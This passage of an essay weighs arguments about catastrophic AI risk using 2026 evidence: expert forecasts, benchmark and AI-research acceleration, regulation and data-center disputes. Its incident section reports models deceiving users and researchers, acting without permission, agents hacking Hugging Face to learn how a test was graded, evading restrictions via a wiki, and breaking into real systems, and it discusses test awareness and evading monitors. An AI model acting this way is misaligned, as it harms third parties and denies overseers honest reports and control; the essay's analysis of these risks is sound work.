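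The institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the median estimate for 2030 rises to 1%, and the estimates overall are roughly five times as high.

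| Who | What they were estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| Concerned experts | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Skeptical forecasters | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Expert panel, if progress is slow | More than 10% of humanity killed, by 2100 | 2% |

Part of the spread comes from differences in the questions. An AI that took control of the world but killed nobody could count as a catastrophe in the first three rows but not in the last. An AI that killed a fifth of humanity would count in the last row, but not in the others if people later recovered. The panel's answers also assume a particular speed of progress, while the other answers include each person's guess about that speed.

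That guess matters because experts have sometimes expected progress to be slower than it was. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published an AI-made solution to one of them. This early success is a reason to take the panel's estimates for rapid progress seriously, though it doesn't refute the 60% forecast.

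The way researchers ask the question may also change the answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presents criticism of the AI Impacts survey, including its framing. A later survey from University College London let AI researchers describe their concerns in their own words. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) uses the later survey's result to argue that asking for the probability of a ready-made disaster pushes people toward extreme answers. But the two surveys measured different things. Most drivers asked what worried them about tomorrow wouldn't mention a fatal crash, but they would give it a probability above zero if asked how likely it was.

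Estimates of AI risk also depend on who is asked. Intelligibberish reports that only 21% of surveyed experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all seek resources and try to avoid being switched off. The people who knew most about such ideas were the most worried. The arguments may have persuaded them, or people who were already worried may have chosen to study the arguments. People who work full-time on preventing AI catastrophe tend to give especially high estimates, but they would be unlikely to choose that job if they thought the risk was tiny.

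Superforecasters have a better record than most experts, but they earned it on questions that events settled within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinction. They often start from how rarely such disasters have happened, while the concerned experts reason from what advanced AI might do, so the dispute about reference classes also affects the estimates. Much of the disagreement between the two groups is about whether the danger will come this century. When the institute asked them about a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a probability of about 30% and the concerned group about 40%.

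Some disagreement would remain even if everyone answered the same question. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, so a single figure from any one of them is less definite than it looks.

Safety regulators would not usually tolerate the higher estimates. Many risk management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable" and would normally require action to reduce it, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Jones's limits are looser in some cases and stricter in others. The skeptics' 0.12% is below every limit in his table, so they could favor building AI even if γ were 3 and AI cured no diseases. The concerned group's 20% exceeds his limits when γ is 2 or 3, unless AI greatly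 lengthens people's lives.

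## What AI systems have shown so far

Forecasts of catastrophe depend on claims about how AI systems behave, and people can now check some of those claims against real systems. Narayanan and Kapoor, who make a version of the pattern argument, predict that AI may advance quickly in laboratories but will change the economy slowly, and that people will find and fix its faults much as they did with earlier technologies. People who make the exception argument predicted that AI would improve quickly across many fields and start to speed up its own development, and that capable systems would pursue goals nobody had intended. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but almost any outcome would be consistent with that claim.

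### How quickly scores have risen

The ARC-AGI-3 test gives an AI system small game-like puzzles without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, according to a foundation statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

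That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup the same model scored 70.3%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The thirty-point gap between the OpenAI model's scores on the two setups shows that the engineering around a model still matters a lot, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But going from almost nothing to 70% in eight months is very fast.

A model's performance on puzzles is a poor guide to how well it does useful work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures how long skilled people take to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length has grown exponentially. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The time it takes for the task length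 to double changed by less than 10% in every version, but the estimated lengths could be 2.3 times too long or too short.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that about 34% of the tasks in the collection METR drew on have public solutions, which models have almost certainly seen in training. If seeing the solutions helps every model equally, METR's graph exaggerates what models can do but not how fast they improve. If newer models have memorized more of the answers, the graph exaggerates their rate of improvement too.

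Rapid progress on tests fits the exception argument slightly better. It can't count for much, because both arguments allow for fast progress in laboratories.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI's effect on AI research is a better test because predictions about it differed. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected a loop of self-improvement within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to one.

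METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data from the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses these figures to calculate that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

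Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project were surprised by their own estimate. They now all think that in 2027 developers will probably build AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, unless developers deliberately slow down.

Anthropic defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause of the increase. In the documents for its stock-market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

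Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The lower end of the range, 1.3, would also be a much smaller increase than a doubling.

Even a real doubling wouldn't show that an explosion in AI capabilities will follow. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models do more research work, that work must produce more research despite limited computers for experiments, and the research must produce better models. He thinks the first step is much stronger than he used to believe. Progress has doubled without a shortage of computers holding it back, which he says rules out the strongest views some economists hold about bottlenecks. But a shortage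 could still come later, so he considers an explosion "far from inevitable."

Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounded, but she calls this a naive extrapolation, and people disagree about whether the acceleration will compound. So far, the exception argument has predicted the acceleration better. A twofold speedup makes it easier to imagine the discontinuity that Narayanan said would overturn the idea of AI as a normal technology, though it is not itself that discontinuity.

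### Mathematics, proteins and cryptography

The exception argument also holds that one kind of system will be able to do many kinds of work. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes where the method came from. In November, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) showed that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins, which usually requires specialized biology software. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News, and specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

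In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found the weaknesses, which are in the underlying mathematics, while testing unreleased models.

Electricity was a general technology too, but engineers had to design a separate machine for each use. The results in these three fields came from models that weren't built for any single field, which fits the exception argument well. However, success is fairly easy to recognize in all three fields. A computer can check a proof, a laboratory can measure whether a protein binds, and mathematicians can confirm that a code-breaking method works. Checking whether a manager has run a hospital well is much harder, so these results are weaker evidence that AI can do that kind of work.

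The companies' response to the cryptography findings fits the pattern argument better. They told the American government, restricted access to the findings, and kept their methods secret. They also brought forward their own systems' switch to newer standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Those standards use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses, so engineers had a substitute available, as did the chemists who replaced CFCs. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) takes the companies' statement as a strong sign that no "cryptography apocalypse" is imminent.

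This worked partly because the first people known to have found the weaknesses wanted to fix them. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to keep looking for weaknesses, but if she is right, less careful people may soon be able to find them too. Outsiders also can't judge how serious the danger is, because the companies haven't said which systems have the weaknesses.

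### Slower change outside the laboratory

People have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that about 39% of working-age Americans had used generative AI two years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and personal computers had taken three years to reach about the same level.

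But many people used AI only occasionally. The same researchers estimated that it assisted with 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The comparison with personal computers also favors AI, because a personal computer in 1984 was an expensive purchase, while a chatbot runs on a phone that people already own. More people use AI now, and more of them use it for work, so the 2024 figures are better evidence about its early spread than about its present role. The figures are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between trying a tool and reorganizing work around it.

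AI companies have adopted AI much faster. In its June progress report, METR (2026) says that agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, were doing significant engineering work at these companies. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a critic's list of complaints about Anthropic, including the claim that its AI model Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. The exception argument is mainly about AI companies, so slow adoption elsewhere does little to weaken it.

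Total employment has changed little. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America, although hiring had stalled. Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the 1.7 million or so people American employers typically lay off or dismiss each month. Goldman also estimated that construction connected with data centers had added 319,000 jobs above the trend.

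Layoff counts leave out people whom companies never hired. A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, and listed AI as a possible cause. But white-collar employment began to fall in the spring of 2023, when AI could do far less than it can now, so something else probably explains at least the early part of the decline. The effect on jobs so far fits the pattern argument better, although people who expect sudden change later also expected modest effects at first.

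A similar delay appears in science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. When ideas become easier to produce, experiments and checking hold up the work. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this kind of limit, which also weakens the claim that pausing AI would delay cures by as much as AI speeds up thinking. AI research may avoid this limit for longer, because many of its experiments run on computers and finish in hours or days.

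Self-driving cars are the best example of AI that spread slowly and safely. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) describes how Waymo began with safety drivers in sunny suburbs of Phoenix with simple street grids, and expanded as its cars became more reliable. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Skorburg thinks companies did the reverse with today's AI agents, releasing them when they were very capable but not yet reliable. He argues that their unreliability protects us from an AI takeover for now, but that this protection won't last.

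### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but did worse than its immediate predecessor on two measures of alignment. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

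*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said a new model "didn't quite meet the bar." This is what Narayanan and Kapoor would hope for, since the company tested a product, found a fault and withheld the product at its own expense. The delay was short. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, according to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

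As the exception argument also predicted, a model here became more capable and less honest at the same time. Engineers improving a steam engine didn't have to worry that it would misreport its pressure. But the tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra because its deception was easy enough to detect, and they can't show how often a model has deceived testers successfully.

Other faults became known only after they had affected outsiders. During the summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet while the company was testing them. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also mention agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and others that attacked a software repository. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien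 (2026) write that OpenAI's agents began breaking loose in May, but that the company said little about it until the end of July.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another incident, involving the company's model Claude Mythos 5. Britain's AI Security Institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

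In four other cases, Claude models broke into real systems after testers had told them they were in a simulation with no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The company found three of these cases by searching about 141,000 records of its models' work. It didn't find the fourth, which happened in January, until August. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, though the company used Claude to review the 9.2 million records flagged by a first scan, and a faulty reviewer could miss the same kinds of problem.

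People disagree about what caused such incidents. According to the list that Mowshowitz reprints, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its own incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. The misconfiguration does explain part of what happened, because a model that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to hold back. It can't explain why OpenAI's agents broke into another company to learn how to get better grades. They were probably pursuing what their training had rewarded, as a coding system does when it rewrites its tests, but they attacked a third party to do it.

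AI safety researchers mostly see the incidents as a crisis of alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between theirs and that of cybersecurity specialists. The incidents support Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier advice to limit what AI systems can reach, because nearly all the damage required internet access. The incidents also show that companies can fail to take this simple precaution.

This kind of failure fits the exception argument better, since earlier machines did not invent their own ways around restrictions as these AI systems did. But events have so far been closer to the pattern argument, because small failures came before any large one and people learned from them. The British institute no longer leaves internet access on by default, and Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both companies reported slowing some training to improve safety.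 Companies noticed these faults within months, whereas governments took about fifty years to limit the lead in gasoline.

### Safety that depends on weakness

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that its models pose little risk, and has usually agreed more with the conclusion than with the reasoning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already relied partly on Claude Opus 4's limited capabilities.

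METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no." METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the survey alone, but it agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model couldn't do the research.

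In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a broader claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the company's models had limited capabilities, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

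Limited capabilities are a good reason to think that a particular model is safe, whatever it might try to do. But this reason gets weaker every time models improve, even if nothing else about them gets worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance of trying if it could, and a 50% chance of getting past safeguards if it tried. The overall risk is 1% × 10% × 50%, or one in 2,000. If the next model is just as well behaved and just as closely guarded, but has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk rises to one in 40. To bring it back down to one in 2,000, developers would have to improve training and safeguards enough to cut the risk fiftyfold.

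Greater capability may also make the other two figures worse. A more capable model may be better at evading the people and software that monitor it, and at noticing when it is being tested. METR (2026) raised this test awareness in March as a possible weakness in Anthropic's alignment tests. Comparing a model's behavior when watched and unwatched works only if the model can't tell the difference.

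The evidence that models are too weak to be dangerous is also eroding. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low." Anthropic's models also now do so well on its best task-based tests of research ability that the tests can no longer measure their improvement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and behavior might change suddenly as models grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

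This evidence doesn't show that later models will be dangerous. Developers may get better at training and monitoring them, and METR's concern is that Anthropic hasn't shown that its methods would be enough. People who make the pattern argument can fairly say that engineers often begin with weak machines and develop safety methods as the machines get stronger, as happened with boilers, which became safer while their pressure rose. But engineers could measure how much pressure a boiler would bear, while Cotra writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

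### How much a record without catastrophe can show

AI has not caused an existential catastrophe, or anything close to one. This barely favors the pattern argument, because we would expect the same if the exception argument were right. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning is about superintelligence, which nobody has built. Suppose someone starts out thinking the two arguments are equally likely to be right, and puts the chance of getting this far without a catastrophe at 100% if the pattern argument is right and 99.9% if the exception argument is. (These figures are also invented.) The record should lower their confidence in the exception argument from 50% to about 49.97%.

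The record so far is limited evidence about future AI systems because they will differ from present ones. A nuclear reactor usually kept running from one year to the next, so each year of operation was evidence about how the same machine would perform later. But AI companies replace their models every few months, and people worry most about the replacements.

Even for present systems, good behavior on average may be a poor guide to the worst cases. Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke (2026), in *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, estimated the cost of mistakes in 25,400 sessions in which AI agents wrote software for their organization, Apollo Research. The costliest 1% of sessions accounted for 20% of the total. The two mathematical curves that best fit the data gave very different predictions for 10,000 times as many sessions. The worst session would typically cost about $10,000 under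 one curve and about $760,000 under the other. These were mostly ordinary coding mistakes, so the figures don't directly measure the risk of extinction. But if 25,400 sessions are too few to establish how bad the worst coding mistake will be, we can't infer from a few years without a catastrophe how bad the worst failure of a much stronger system would be.

Researchers also disagree about whether rare failures are the main danger. In an exchange published as *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026), Rohan Subramani estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI systems already do approximately what people intend on the vast majority of requests. He still thought the few remaining cases could put the risk of existential catastrophe from misalignment above 10%. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the risk probably comes from systems that consistently have large unintended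 goals. If Cotton-Barratt is right, the good everyday behavior of today's models is more reassuring, provided it is genuine and later models share it.

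## Disputes over AI rules and data centers

Critics of cultural pessimism fear that caution will slow AI as it slowed nuclear power. By late 2026, the American government had begun to intervene in the release of AI models, and hundreds of local groups were fighting the data centers that AI runs on. The two disputes involve mostly different people with different worries, and neither has slowed AI nearly as much as regulation slowed nuclear reactors.

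### What developers must do before they release a model

No U.S. federal law requires a company to get permission before training or releasing an AI model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that called for a voluntary review. Developers can let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get access. The review covers only models whose hacking abilities pass a secret threshold set by the government. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

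Ten days later, the government halted two models anyway. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Amazon had told officials about a way to get past Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down. Kahn (2026) wrote on July 2 in *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* that both models were back. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and got approval for a wider launch about two weeks later.

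Critics on the left and the right see this as effectively a licensing system. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the liberal Center for American Progress accepts that officials may have had good reason to act against Mythos, but objects that a president can now decide in secret which companies may release their models and who gets to use them first. For example, one political party might get a powerful new model before an election while the other has to wait. The libertarian Cato Institute compares the arrangement to the Food and Drug Administration, and expects that an AI equivalent would punish companies the government dislikes.

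The administration finished the details of the review in August but has kept them from the public. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported one of the exemptions in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the review covers. The National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models pass it, so nobody outside the government can catch its mistakes, as the Federation of American Scientists points out in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

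Some states have their own AI rules. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill in Congress that would override state AI laws for three years. One safety group thinks the bill does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

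The European Union has binding rules, but they don't require approval before release either. The strictest ones generally apply to models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. The Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Only the Commission enforces these rules, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers and make them withdraw a model. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. Companies that follow the code send the Commission a report on each model's risks before release, but they don't have to wait for a reply.

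Licensing a reactor is much harder. In the United States, a company may not build a reactor until it convinces the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the design and the site are safe. The commission took almost four years to license the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and the first of them opened eleven years later. In 2025 Trump told the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, which is still about eighteen times as long as the AI review. AI developers can also decline their review and go ahead unless the government steps in. But the reactor rules are public, so builders and critics can at least argue about them.

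AI developers have therefore lost weeks rather than the years that reactor builders lost. Critics of cultural pessimism can reply that nuclear rules also started out much lighter than they became. The events of June support the worry that AI rules will grow in the same way, since the government went from a voluntary review to a forced shutdown in ten days. But they don't fit the idea that a timid culture is to blame, because the officials who halted the models were worried about hacking and work for an administration that promotes AI.

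The rules also barely address the gravest warnings about AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that federal policy has shifted from AI safety, such as giving systems human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. A model that hid its aims but was poor at hacking could fall outside the review.

### How much building opponents have stopped

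Training and running AI takes many data centers, which are warehouses full of computers. Five technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centers in 2026, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026). Local opposition has also grown. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI firm 10a Labs, counted at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, that were delayed or canceled in the first three months of 2026. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same three months.

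The $130 billion combines projects that will never happen with projects that may just start late. In Data Center Watch's first report, which covered May 2024 to March 2025, opponents had blocked $18 billion worth of projects and delayed $46 billion. It is also hard to tell how much of a delay opposition caused. A developer in Wake County, North Carolina, withdrew its plans for a 250-megawatt site after protests and petitions, but it blamed changes to the zoning rules. Data Center Watch also lists the aging electrical grid and regulatory compliance among the obstacles to projects.

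The total looks smaller beside what companies plan to build. Project Jupiter, which Oracle and OpenAI are building in New Mexico, would cost $165 billion, more than the reported value of all 75 projects combined. Grist reports that opponents are fighting about 1,500 planned data centers, and the 75 are about 5% of those. The 75 cover only three months, though, so the share could grow.

By June 2026, about a dozen states had considered a moratorium, which temporarily stops new projects across a whole area. Proposals in Maine and Oklahoma failed, but New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul at first would not say whether she would sign it, but by late August she had ordered a one-year ban, which should run until the summer of 2027. Many local governments have also acted, including Prince George's County in Maryland and several counties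 in Indiana. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers permanently.

Data centers were also a major issue in the 2026 midterm elections, although few people had heard of them two years earlier. Trump said that if he were a mayor or governor, he would want one for the jobs and tax revenue. But he admitted that they needed "a little public relations help." Politicians in both parties distanced themselves from data centers. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, promised to end a tax break for them worth more than $1 billion a year. Building trades unions supported the industry, and their members often answered residents' complaints at council meetings.

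In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) doesn't expect the Democrats' strong results in November to end the country's patchwork of AI rules. Voters had many other reasons for their choices, so the results are weak evidence of what they think of AI. Races dominated by data centers are better evidence. In 2025, for example, the Democrat John McAuliff won a seat in Virginia's legislature after working hard to link his Republican opponent to the data centers of Loudoun County, which has more of them than anywhere else in the world.

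### Objections to the building

As the Gallup answers showed, most opponents object to the data center itself and the resources it uses. Grist also reports disputes over land and tax breaks, and distrust of technology companies and their owners. Some people come to local meetings because they fear AI itself. Republican officials more often mention tax breaks and strain on the grid, while Democrats more often mention the environment. In one survey, 53% of conservative Republicans opposed a data center in their area, compared with 44% of moderate Republicans, so the opposition is not simply the environmental movement that fought nuclear power in the 1970s.

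Some of these complaints are sound whatever one thinks of AI. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI began running a data center without going through permitting, according to The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*. The data center polluted the air of an already heavily polluted community. More than a dozen local officials had signed agreements not to discuss the project, and even some city council members knew nothing about it. In New Mexico, an environmental group accuses the state of approving a well permit for Project Jupiter without giving the public the legally required notice. Farmers and ranchers there worry about their water rights during a drought.

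The evidence on electricity bills is mixed. Rogelberg cites studies projecting that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. Grist, which is generally sympathetic to environmental concerns, wrote in February that data centers were not yet the main reason for rising bills in most places. The effect varies a great deal by region, so whether a data center is to blame for a higher bill can depend on the state.

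Companies can spend money to fix most of the problems that data centers cause their neighbors. Some states are trying to make data centers pay for their own electricity supply, limit their water use and disclose more about their operations. A company that did all this would give its neighbors much less to complain about, but it wouldn't make the AI it trained there any less dangerous.

### Allies with the wrong reasons

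This puts people who like building things but fear AI in an awkward position. Jeff Kaufman, for example, is inclined to favor better technology and more construction. But he fears that AI will let ordinary people create pandemics, that it will make totalitarian surveillance easier to maintain, and that it will gain control of critical systems without adequate safeguards. He left his job to work on one of these dangers.

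Kaufman thinks that people massively overstate how much energy and water AI uses, and that society can build solar power and desalination plants to supply more. He is also unpersuaded by complaints that AI is unreliable, since people tend to compare its typical judgment with human judgment at its best. He takes other everyday concerns seriously, such as cheating in schools and scams that no longer need human labor. He expects AI to increase employment at first, as railroads increased demand for horses, and then to make workers as marginal as horses became.

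People who object to AI's water use would choose to slow AI down, as Kaufman would. Successful political movements usually include people with very different values, so he could keep quiet about his disagreement with their reasons. He is reluctant to, because the same habit of emphasizing the downsides of every change has done harm in housing, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. For now he still objects to arguments he thinks are wrong, while trying to say more about where he agrees. A reader replied that if he wants people to make good decisions, he has easier ways to help than arguing with those who already roughly agree with him.

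That may be true of Kaufman's time, but relying on arguments about water also has a practical risk. A company can win over people who care about water by recycling it, and Kaufman would then lose his allies without getting any of the safeguards he wants. If he helps opponents stop a data center with an environmental lawsuit, he also strengthens a tool that other people use against apartments and power lines. Data centers are helping to revive nuclear power, too. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for twenty years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed because it was unprofitable.

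Crawford anticipated a version of this problem in his 2024 exchange with Collier. He urged effective altruists to watch how their ideas worked out in politics, warning that they could otherwise become neo-Luddites "in practice and in effect," even if they still considered themselves friends of technology. He was referring to licenses and approval agencies, which he opposes. He suggested Underwriters Laboratories as a better model. This private organization began testing electrical parts and building materials in the late nineteenth century and helped greatly reduce the number of fires. Crawford thought METR could do something similar for AI.

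Collier replied that competent regulators can be good for an industry, as they have been for aviation. But she admitted that effective altruists have major disagreements about policy and no central leadership to settle them. If she is right, nobody can stop some of them from joining campaigns that others consider harmful.

So far, events only partly support Crawford's warning. Residents would probably fight data centers even if nobody had warned about misalignment, and groups that focus on advanced AI mostly have other demands. For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* sets out minimum conditions for federal rules on the most capable models.

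However, some politicians have combined the two causes. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers, partly to give democracy a chance to catch up with AI. If AI safety advocates supported the moratorium, Crawford's description would fit them better, because it would also stop data centers whose computers do nothing dangerous.

### The split in the abundance movement

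The abundance movement wants government to make it easier to build housing, energy and infrastructure. Its name comes from "abundance agenda", a phrase the journalist Derek Thompson coined in 2022. The movement became widely known through *Abundance*, the 2025 book he wrote with Ezra Klein. The book opens with an imagined future in which everyone shares the wealth that AI creates.

The New Republic argues that the abundance movement's enthusiasm for AI is becoming a political burden. The movement's 2025 conference had as many sessions on AI as on housing, and one of its sponsors was a trade group funded by leading AI companies. Inclusive Abundance, the movement's main organizing group, lists AI among its five core policy areas, but not public transport. But Marshall Kosloff, who hosted the conference, recalled answering a question about the movement's position on AI with "We want nothing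 to do with that." Thompson likes AI but has written about its drawbacks.

Some of the movement's money comes from people who also worry about AI. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, set up a $120 million fund for abundance causes and has long been one of the largest funders of AI safety research. Someone can consistently support both, but doing so becomes difficult when a county has to vote on a data center.

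The New Republic also thinks data centers undermine the movement's central claim. Thompson and Klein complain that America can't build because too many people can block a project, yet companies are building data centers very quickly. The magazine says the public meetings, air quality rules and lawsuits that the movement criticizes are now communities' main protection, and it sees Memphis as an example of what happens without them. It adds that data centers are now raising land prices and making it harder to build homes.

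Part of this argument is weaker than it looks. The data center boom may show only that slow procedures keep out builders with less money, since some of the world's richest companies can afford lawyers and years of delay, while someone who wants to build forty apartments often can't. Critics in Memphis accuse xAI of ignoring existing permit rules. A supporter of abundance can want strict pollution limits and still oppose procedures that let anyone delay a project for years. The New Republic itself acknowledges that different rules apply to housing, power lines and data centers.

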